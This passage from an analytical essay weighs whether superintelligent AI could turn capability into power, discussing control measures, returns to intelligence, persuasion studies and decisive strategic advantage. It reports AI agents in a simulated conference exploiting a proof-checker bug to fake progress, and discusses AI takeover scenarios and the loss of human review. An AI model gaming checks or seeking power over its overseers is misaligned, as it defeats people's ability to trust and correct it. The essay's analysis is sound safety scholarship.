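Narayanan and Kapoor's most important argument for strategy is about how people could lose control of AI. A system becomes more capable, gains power as a result, and then uses that power against human interests. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly expect capable systems to gain power and try to make sure they use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they would rather keep capable systems from gaining power. To do this, a company can give an AI system only the access it needs for its current task, make its actions reversible, audit it, and install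 circuit breakers that halt it when something looks wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it.

They also expect market forces to encourage this. Among developers of self-driving cars, they say, Waymo reportedly had a strong safety culture and became the leader in safety, the more aggressive Cruise was due to shut down in 2025, and the notoriously lax Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The example is fair, but crashes happen in public and the company usually pays for them. A laboratory that gives its own research agents too much access may not discover the mistake for weeks, and outsiders may never hear about it.

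In their account, safety concerns also slow deployment. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, developed a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been "predicting" sepsis from the treatment. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to be careful with complicated models.

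Readers sometimes overlook the essay's limits. It explicitly leaves out military AI, where a government would most fear falling behind. It describes a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they don't know what comes after that. So even if they are right about the next few decades, they haven't shown that AI will never outgrow human control.

### Whether newer models count against them

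In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that it was strange to see people adopt their view after being disappointed by GPT-5. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so one weak model was never evidence for their view, and by the same reasoning, one strong model isn't much evidence against it. In February 2026, as Sarma and colleagues report, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". But Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that AI development relies heavily on AI, and they expected AI's role to grow gradually.

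This defence is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to test against what each new model can do. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports a more useful test, apparently from Narayanan, who would change his evaluation significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would have to handle the untidy details of somebody's life without a company first building an application for each task, and Narayanan and Kapoor think building those applications is the slow part.

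Another way to test the claim that people with AI will stay ahead of AI is to compare how well an AI does a task alone with how well a skilled person does it using the same AI. If the person improves the result, people are still contributing something. If the result stays the same or gets worse, the task has become like chess, where people no longer improve on the AI's play. Cotra's "supremacy" milestone applies the same comparison to whole sectors of the economy. The dispute is then about how many important tasks will become like chess and how soon, which people can answer without measuring intelligence.

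### Chollet on intelligence and its situation

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, made the related argument that intelligence always depends on a particular body, environment and culture. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably die within days, because human brains are specialised for living as humans, and that children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities. He added that most people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve anything exceptional, which suggests that brainpower is usually not what holds people back.

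Chollet concluded that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. One mind that became much cleverer would still be limited by its surroundings. Civilisation does improve itself, but doing so takes billions of people and a great deal of accumulated knowledge, so he didn't expect one AI system to do it alone.

Surroundings matter, but so does having a brain that can use what human culture offers. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a chimpanzee called Gua at home with their baby son. She had much the same surroundings as the boy but never learned to speak. The chimpanzee throat may be part of the reason, but chimpanzees that later researchers taught to sign never got close to a child's conversation either.

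Chollet's argument is strongest against a brilliant mind that starts with nothing. Today's AI systems start with most of what he says makes people intelligent, because developers train them on text and software, which contain a large part of civilisation's knowledge. The systems lack bodies, money, legal rights and people's trust. Whether they can get these is the same question as whether capability turns into power, so Chollet's argument depends on the same point as Narayanan and Kapoor's.

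### The AI Futures Project's reply

The fullest reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It answers the objection that intelligence has no single scale with a joke from a 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, because people might compare length, weight or volume. But a jumbo jet is larger by any of these measures. Similarly, it makes little sense to ask whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but both were certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

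This answers the claim that "more intelligent" is always meaningless. It doesn't help much with jagged systems, which are like the snake, and every AI system so far has been jagged. If AI ever reaches the jumbo jet stage, the objection about scales will no longer matter.

The AI Futures Project also sees no reason why the limit on performance should be at human level. In forecasting, for example, someone writing in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible. Philip Tetlock's research, begun around 1985, later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and better ways of combining forecasts have since raised the standard again. The group concedes that forecasting was a well-chosen example and may be closer to its limit than most fields. The history of forecasting shows that people have set the limit too low before, which is a reason to doubt such estimates, but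 it doesn't show how much room for improvement is left.

The two sides also disagree about how quickly AI can learn. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because each round of improvement required driving safely on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the need to practice on real roads can't explain the decades. The cars needed far more practice than a person does, and future AI systems may not. This reply is good for driving, where one learner's practice is enough, but weaker for developing a new drug, because even a perfect learner has to wait for patients to respond.

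The group says that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is deployed. Hospitals may take decades to trust an official sepsis tool, but many doctors already ask ChatGPT whether their treatment plans miss anything, and they don't need the hospital's approval. The users who matter most in the group's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model for research on the day training finishes. So slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not prevent AI capabilities from increasing rapidly inside the company, though it would slow the effects on everyone else.

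### The problem with counting AI on the human side

Google DeepMind's definition compares AI with human experts who have only the technology of 2010. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's main point that real people will have AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison has a more basic problem, because it counts the AI as part of the human team. Such a team can always do at least as well as the AI alone, provided that it knows when to follow the AI's advice, but this doesn't prevent the AI from taking power from the humans.

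Narayanan and Kapoor say that control becomes much easier if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance. That is true only if the assisting AI acts in those people's interests, which is part of what control is supposed to achieve. They suggest using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones, which may answer this objection. If a simple program can detect when a much more capable system is misbehaving, people can rely on the program without trusting the system. Nobody knows how large the difference in capability can become before this stops working. Their case against the concept of superintelligence depends more on that limit than on how anyone defines intelligence.

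### System X and the world around it

Nobody can say whether System X is transformative under Karnofsky's main definition until somebody uses it. It fails his jobs test because it has no robots and so much of the world's work is physical. It might come closer on wages, since office work tends to pay more, but its description doesn't include its costs or how good it is at law or medicine. It can't do all the work of scientists unaided if that work needs a laboratory, but it might qualify if the technology that transformed the world turned out to be pure software.

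System X has reached only one of the three stages, capability. Its owners could use every copy for their own research for a year with almost no effect on economic statistics.

Drexler's distinction separates two versions of System X that the earlier definitions treat alike. System X is a million services if its owners rent out the copies one task at a time and erase their memories afterwards, but it is an agent if the copies share their memories and work towards one long-term goal. Both versions have the same skills and would get the same score on a test of skills, but a rival government should worry about who the customers are in the first case and what the goal is in the second.

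Narayanan and Kapoor would say that System X is not superintelligent. They would be right about negotiation and planning, because a good negotiator using it would do better than it does alone. Their claim is less certain for software. If a leading programmer's help no longer improved its code, System X would have surpassed people at programming, as computers have at chess. Even then, its power would depend on its access. A System X that can only edit files on an isolated test machine has very little power, while one that can spend its owners' money and hire people could acquire the laboratories and robots that its description leaves out.

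## How much more intelligence can achieve

Narayanan and Kapoor think that for many tasks, external constraints limit performance more than a lack of intelligence does. Whether they are right depends on the returns to intelligence, or how much more can be achieved when intelligence rises and everything else stays fixed. If the returns are high, a superintelligence might cure most diseases or outmanoeuvre a government soon after being switched on. If they are low, it would spend most of its time waiting for test results, deliveries and permission.

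### The human example

The usual case for high returns to intelligence is Bostrom's comparison of humans with other animals, of which chimpanzees are the closest example. Chimpanzees are stronger than people and have hands that can grip tools, yet at most a few hundred thousand survive in the wild, mostly where people allow it. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. If that difference enabled humans to reach the moon, another difference of the same size might achieve a great deal more. The case also relies on the fact that science and technology come from thinking. The sand and metal ores used to make computer chips already existed in the Stone Age, but nobody knew how to make chips from them.

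The objection, close to Chollet's, is that people rule the planet because there are billions of them and each generation inherits what earlier ones learned. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of malnutrition in a part of Australia where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers were presumably no less intelligent than the local people, but they hadn't learned from earlier generations how to prepare the local food. Experiments also support the objection. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to apes and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, and far better at learning from others.

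Human history is a poor measure of the returns to intelligence because it offers no case where only intelligence changed. Language and culture also changed between apes and people, so comparing the two gives intelligence too much credit. Since the Stone Age, culture has changed enormously and brains hardly at all, but comparing that period with today gives intelligence too little credit, because chimpanzees could not have built the same culture however long they had.

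Like Chollet's argument, the objection is weaker against AI systems, which start with much of human culture and can be multiplied by copying. Genewein and colleagues think AI systems might eventually develop their own culture much faster than people did, because copies can share experience directly.

They also describe a hypothesis that points the other way. Their co-author Alexander Lerchner proposes an "abstraction barrier", meaning that an AI trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. If a modern model were trained on just as much text, but all of it from before Newton, it seems very unlikely that it would reason its way to general relativity without calculus or a theory of gravity. But people didn't manage this quickly either. Einstein published general relativity more than two centuries after Newton published his laws, and he needed the mathematics and measurements that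 others had produced in between. The example shows how much each idea depends on earlier ones, but not how long a machine would take to find the next.

### Amodei's account

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the idea of returns to intelligence from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots hardly helps. Amodei asks which inputs would run out if intelligence became plentiful.

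He calls the AI he has in mind "powerful AI" because he dislikes the term AGI. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can do whatever a person can do through a computer, such as ordering materials or directing an experiment, and it can work on a task for weeks without supervision. It has no body, though it can control robots and laboratory equipment. The computing power used to train it could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, uses the same description for the level of AI at which he worries about risks to civilisation.

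Amodei lists five things that could hold such a country back. One is the speed of the outside world, since cells grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Another is missing data. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but even much cleverer physicists would have needed an accelerator like the one used in 2012 to confirm it existed. A third is that some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days.

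The fourth kind of limit comes from people's laws, habits and governments. Amodei blames regulation and misplaced fears for much of the disappointing record of nuclear power and supersonic flight. The fifth comes from the laws of physics.

Most of these limits loosen over time. An AI might develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, help build a larger accelerator, or suggest better rules for clinical trials. Amodei therefore expects the other inputs to hold intelligence back severely at first and less later. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on an economics blog, gives more weight to human imperfections and existing laws and institutions. The disagreement matters less in medicine because, as Amodei points out, medicine has an unusually good record of getting its inventions used once regulators have approved them.

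### Why he expects high returns in biology

Amodei thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or cheap genome sequencing. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years.

He gives three reasons for thinking that these discoveries depend on talent. The same few people often make several of them. Many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. And the successful projects were often small ones that nobody had expected much from, so money can't have been the main constraint.

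This evidence is suggestive, but each piece of it has another explanation. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets better students and equipment, which help with the next. CRISPR was delayed partly because scientists had to run experiments to learn how the bacterial system cut DNA. And people remember the small projects that succeeded but forget the thousands that failed.

Amodei doubts that biology could go a hundred times faster, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them. Even a tenfold speedup would require less time on experiments as well as faster thinking. If a discovery now takes five years of thinking and five of experiments, an AI that thought instantly would still have to cut the experiments to one year, by running more of them at once or needing fewer rounds.

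Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. The number they need falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works five times as well needs about a twenty-fifth as many patients. If more intelligence led to better drugs, trials could be smaller without any change to the rules. But a trial to test whether a drug prevents deaths over ten years may still take ten years.

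In a footnote, Amodei says he thinks powerful AI will probably help build still more powerful AI, but he doesn't expect this to change the picture much, because the other inputs will increasingly limit what the extra intelligence achieves. This is the weakest step in the essay, because it assumes that a much more intelligent system would face about the same obstacles as a country of geniuses. Such a system might find ways around them that the geniuses would miss, though nobody has evidence about this because no such system exists.

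### What theory can rule out

Genewein and colleagues list more fundamental limits on ASI. Nothing can send information faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The weather, living organisms and economies run in real time, and nobody can simulate them precisely enough to avoid waiting to see what happens. Moving and assembling matter takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter may be physically impossible. No measurement is perfectly precise. Some problems take an impractical amount of computation, and others are provably unsolvable by any program, such as determining whether any given program will eventually stop.

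These limits apply to any mind, but they hardly ever settle whether a superintelligence could do something people care about. Genewein and colleagues use the example of chess. Perfect play would require searching more positions than any computer could ever examine, so a superintelligence couldn't play provably perfect chess. It would still beat every human, because existing programs already do so after searching a tiny fraction of those positions.

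The same is true of many practical problems. A delivery company can't always find the shortest route through a thousand addresses, but a route 1% longer is good enough. To show that something is beyond a superintelligence in practice, theorists would have to prove that even a good approximation takes too much computation. They have such proofs for some problems, but not for curing ageing or restoring the climate. Genewein and colleagues add that for many problems the only way to learn whether a good approximation exists may be to find it and run it.

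This argument refutes the claim that complexity theory makes a superintelligence harmless, but it gives no reason to think that a good approximation exists for any particular problem.

Diminishing returns to research are a more ordinary limit. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. That is growth of roughly 7% a year over four decades. Finding 18 times as many human experts takes decades, but if AI could do the work, a company could run 18 times as many copies within weeks by buying hardware, or within hours by interrupting other computing jobs. Research could therefore speed up even as ideas got harder to find, provided that the copies didn't all have to wait to use the same laboratory.

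### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that queue. Let *I* be the intelligence available for a job, and let everything else the job needs, such as laboratory time and permission, be a single quantity fixed at 1. Output is 1 when *I* is 1.

If intelligence is a poor substitute for the other inputs, a reasonable formula is

output = 2 / (1/*I* + 1)

As *I* grows, 1/*I* shrinks towards zero and output approaches 2. A thousandfold rise in intelligence raises output to 2 ÷ 1.001, or about 1.998, which is just short of double. If intelligence is a better substitute, output might instead be the square root of *I*, and the same rise would multiply output by about 32.

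In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for left and right shoes, since an extra left shoe is useless without a right one. It is 0.5 in the first formula and 1 in the square-root formula. The table also includes a case where substitution is harder, with an elasticity of 0.25 and the two inputs again counting equally.

| Intelligence (*I*) | Output, elasticity 0.25 | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 |
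|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 2.00 | 31.6 |

When intelligence doubles, the results are almost the same at elasticities of 0.5 and 1. A study of a modest improvement in AI therefore can't show whether a field is about to reach a ceiling or grow thirtyfold. To tell which, researchers would need to observe a very large rise in intelligence while everything else stayed about the same.

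They could also vary the other inputs. If a company with a thousand times the usual intelligence doubled its laboratory space and all its other non-intelligence inputs, its output would almost double at an elasticity of 0.5 but rise by only 41% at an elasticity of 1. Budgets would also help distinguish the two cases. At an elasticity of 1, companies would keep spending about half their money on intelligence, however much intelligence they had. At 0.5, they would soon spend nearly all of it on laboratories, because at *I* = 1,000 another 1% of intelligence adds only about 0.001% to output.

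The calculation holds the other inputs at 1, but Amodei's main argument is that they will rise. If AI-designed robots made laboratories ten times as productive, the other inputs would rise to 10, and the first formula would give an output of 19.8 at *I* = 1,000. Most of the disagreement about returns to intelligence is about how quickly these other inputs can rise.

### More code, but not many more releases

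*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates the elasticity directly for software. It uses data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared what the two did next.

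Demirer and colleagues found that developers who used autocomplete made about 40% more commits, which are saved bundles of changes. With agents that write code alongside the developer, the increase was 140%, and with agents that also work unsupervised it was 180%. But the gains shrank at each later stage. With all three tools, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code, worked on 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them.

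They attribute the pattern to the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate that the elasticity between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which is even less favourable to AI than the first formula. At that elasticity, according to the table, unlimited intelligence would raise output at a single stage by only 26%.

The study isn't a randomised trial, and some developers may have adopted AI just as they were starting a busy project. Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, and found no sign that adopters were pulling ahead before they adopted AI. Counting releases also ignores how much each one contains, and the data exclude software that companies write for their own use.

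An elasticity estimated in 2026 also reflects a process in which people review the code. If AI could review its own work reliably, human effort would no longer be a fixed input at that stage, and the ceiling would rise. The estimate is good evidence about why large gains in coding have had modest effects so far, but poor evidence about a system that can also do the reviewing.

### AI against expert persuaders

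Persuasion, one of Bostrom's six superpowers, has often seemed the most likely way for a superintelligence to overcome its lack of a body. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, then rated it again.

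The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

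The AI's lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters. Normally it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it then did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones.

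These gains seem to come from speed. At the same pace, the AI was about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, which is impressive, but nothing in the results suggests that it had found arguments nobody could resist. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the factual richness of a model's answers mattered more to persuasion than the model's size or whether it tailored the answers to the reader. If the advantage comes from quantity, the reader's attention limits it. Most people need over a minute to read 294 words, so an AI that wrote a thousand times as much would gain very little.

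In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading wouldn't matter to an AI that needed only a single signature, but an AI trying to build a lasting political movement would have to keep talking to people. The experiments also involved paid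 volunteers and strangers, with at most £1 at stake, so they are weak evidence about whether an AI could get an engineer to hand over a password.

### Novices in a laboratory

The gains were much smaller in hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

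Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the main sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't have detected even a fairly large effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the data from all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with AI succeeded, and the AI group finished growing cells about six days earlier.

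Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense if the hard part was learning how to hold a pipette or recognise a healthy culture. But the models' mistakes were also a bottleneck. In the task that required designing pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that more intelligence would presumably have fixed.

The trial therefore can't show what a superintelligence could do for a novice, and the models it used are now more than a year old. It does show that high scores on biology tests didn't translate directly into laboratory results. Professionals with a well-equipped laboratory might gain more from the same advice, because they already have the skills the novices lacked.

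### When feedback is cheap

In mathematics, little stands in the way of testing an idea. The certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis is among the best-checked AI results of 2026. Genewein and colleagues list several others. OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts in one batch, many formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. There is also a Lean version of a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers.

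Other claims are less secure. OpenAI has warned that the results it hasn't formalised may contain errors. Genewein and colleagues cite only OpenAI for a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. They also mention "candidate" refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Those shouldn't count as achievements until specialists have confirmed them. Even after Lean has checked a proof, people still have to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, though that is much easier than reading the whole proof.

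Fast checking raises the returns to intelligence because a system can try something, see that it fails and try again. At one check a second, a single copy gets over 31 million attempts a year. If each test requires growing cells for a week, it gets only 52 rounds. Running a thousand cultures at once produces more data per round, but the system still has only 52 chances a year to learn from the last result. It then has to learn more from each experiment, so the quality of its thinking matters more than its speed. Results on ageing take even longer, and Amodei notes that if researchers doubled the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, they might not know by then that they had succeeded.

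Some hacking allows many attempts, and some may allow only one. In the simulated network attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test models, a failed attempt takes little computing time and the testers can restart the network. In a real company, the first failure may alert the defenders, who then fix the vulnerability. Success in a simulation shows that a model has the skills, but is weaker evidence that it could use them unnoticed. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can also break into a real company's systems.

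Feedback that is easy to get helps only if it is accurate. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let agents replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they couldn't stop the cheating. Someone who looked only at the number of solved problems would have thought the agents were making spectacular progress.

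### System X and its reviewers

System X isn't powerful AI in Amodei's sense. It has enough copies and speed, but it doesn't surpass a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

For an AI with only average negotiating skill, more intelligence would probably help most in mathematics, where the AI could check its own proofs. In drug development, it would soon have to wait for laboratories and negotiate for access to them.

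Software lies in between, because the main bottleneck is human review. Suppose a person needs one hour to review what an expert takes ten hours to write. A copy of System X writes that much every hour and never stops, so it would keep about four full-time reviewers busy. A million copies would need more than four million reviewers, which is far more than any company employs. The owners could leave most of the code unused or let the copies review one another's work. Letting the copies do the review would greatly increase what System X achieves, but it would also remove the people most likely to notice if something was wrong.

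## Whether the first to build it would dominate

If one country builds a superintelligence four months before its nearest rival, the rival may be slightly behind for those months, or it may never catch up. In his 2014 book, Bostrom called a lead that the rival can never close a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), another of the reading-group summaries, explains this as having enough technological and other advantages for "complete world domination". The United States may not have met that standard even from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. A commenter on the summary pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so it might also have survived the loss of a few cities.

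### Bostrom's conditions

A project gets a decisive strategic advantage if it gets far enough ahead of all the others. Bostrom thought this depended heavily on the speed of the takeoff, the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In the historical races he looked at, the leader was between a few months and a few years ahead. A rival three months behind wouldn't have begun its takeoff by the time the leader finished a week-long one, but it would go through nearly all of a ten-year takeoff alongside the leader.

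In a review of the book on his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Bostrom as expecting a takeoff of anything from minutes to years, not decades or centuries. Hanson is sceptical of sudden jumps, because in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice of overall design make a huge difference. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Fodor calls Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff circular, since each is plausible only if some important part of the takeoff is already fast. If Fodor is right, Bostrom hasn't shown that takeoff will be fast, but it still might be.

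A lead also shrinks when ideas spread through published papers, spying or staff who change jobs. In a guest section of KatjaGrace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually reach the whole world, or at least a whole country or wartime coalition. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and it normally earns more by selling the technology than by keeping it to itself. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even that would raise its output to only $10 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of the world economy at the time.

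A commenter replied that the team would only have to outmatch the world's armies, or could steal what it needed. Christiano thought governments would more likely confiscate the assets of a firm that grew so powerful. But AI budgets have grown a great deal since 2014. In an OpenAI paper, *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that US private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024. A project with that budget would need to grow only 100-fold to reach the same $10 trillion.

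The leader must also be willing to use its lead. In 1946 the United States offered to put nuclear technology under international control. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin recognised that America's allies could easily outvote his own. Bostrom argues that an AI might show less restraint than people. Most people won't stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because losing it all would hurt more than doubling it would help. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would be indifferent to that bet and would accept any better odds. It might also have no disloyal officials to fear. But not every AI would value resources this way, and one that faithfully followed its owners' wishes would be as cautious as they were.

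### What a singleton is

If the leader did use its advantage, it might form a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone accepted and enforced. Countries could therefore create a singleton by agreement, without conquest.

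Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually. It could end arms races and solve other problems that independent states can't. The danger is that nobody outside could correct its mistakes. Badly governed countries lose people to their neighbours and learn from their example, but neither could happen with a singleton because it would have no neighbours.

### The arithmetic of leads

Suppose capability doubles at a steady rate, and the follower reaches each level some months after the leader. The ratio between them is then

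leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Lead | Doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| 8 months | 1.59 | 4 | 256 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

A four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as a rival if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles monthly. Doubling the lead squares this ratio, so misjudging the length of a lead matters much more when progress is fast.

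If the leader and the follower both double their capabilities at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a belief that once AI automates AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. For the ratio to grow, the leader must be improving faster, proportionally, than the follower. This can happen even if both take the same path. Suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the first takes four months, and the follower starts one month late. When the leader completes its first doubling, it is 1.2 times as capable as the follower. Three and a half months later it is 2.8 times as capable, and eleven days after that almost nine times, though the follower is still only one month behind. Bottlenecks such as experiments and chip supplies would eventually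 stop this acceleration, but perhaps not before the gap became very large.

### From capability to power

A country with AI twice as capable as its rival's is not necessarily twice as powerful. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* suggests rating countries' ability to make war the way chess federations rate players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. If AI added 100 points a year to a country's strength, a four-month lead would put the leader 33 points ahead, with a 55% chance of winning. If it added 1,200 points a year, the same lead would put the leader 400 points ahead, with about a 90% chance. So even a takeoff that lasted several years could give the leader a large military advantage.

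The comparison with chess fails for nuclear powers, because the loser of a chess game can't destroy the winner. A country that would lose almost any conventional war can still deter an attack if it has missile submarines that nobody can find. A single discovery that exposed them could therefore matter more than any overall ratio, and Pruet and colleagues worry about discoveries of this kind. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, and the submarines might no longer be safe.

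Their paper draws on interviews with senior figures in national security, science and economics. It lists the functions of statecraft that AI may change most: scientific acceleration, situational awareness (knowing what is happening and what may happen next), planning, forecasting and the efficient use of resources. These changes could affect a country's ability to deter or use force, the resources its power depends on, and its understanding of its rivals.

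Planning shows why ratios mislead. Suppose a military move looks attractive until its twelfth consequence, which is a disaster. A planner who sees 10 steps ahead makes the move, and one who sees 13 avoids it. Seeing 26 steps ahead gives no further advantage in this case, so the difference between 10 and 13 matters more than the larger one between 13 and 26.

Some of these functions could also help the follower. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept public-key cryptography secret for years until outside researchers discovered it independently. A sufficiently capable AI could likewise rediscover a rival's technical secrets without stealing them.

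Armed forces also have to adapt to use AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that this adaptation matters more than the technology itself. If an army needs five years to change its training and equipment, a four-month lead in AI models gives it very little advantage.

It also matters who controls an AI's copies. KatjaGrace points out that together they might be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different people might own them. Commenters on her summary disagreed about the opposite case, in which a small force conquers a large one. A few hundred Spaniards under Cortés and Pizarro defeated empires of millions, but disease and many local allies helped them. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a world war. This seems right, and it means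 a country's internal divisions may matter as much as its technology.

### How far behind the followers are

One current measure of a lead is the gap between closed models, which stay on their owners' computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. The gap on its capability index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

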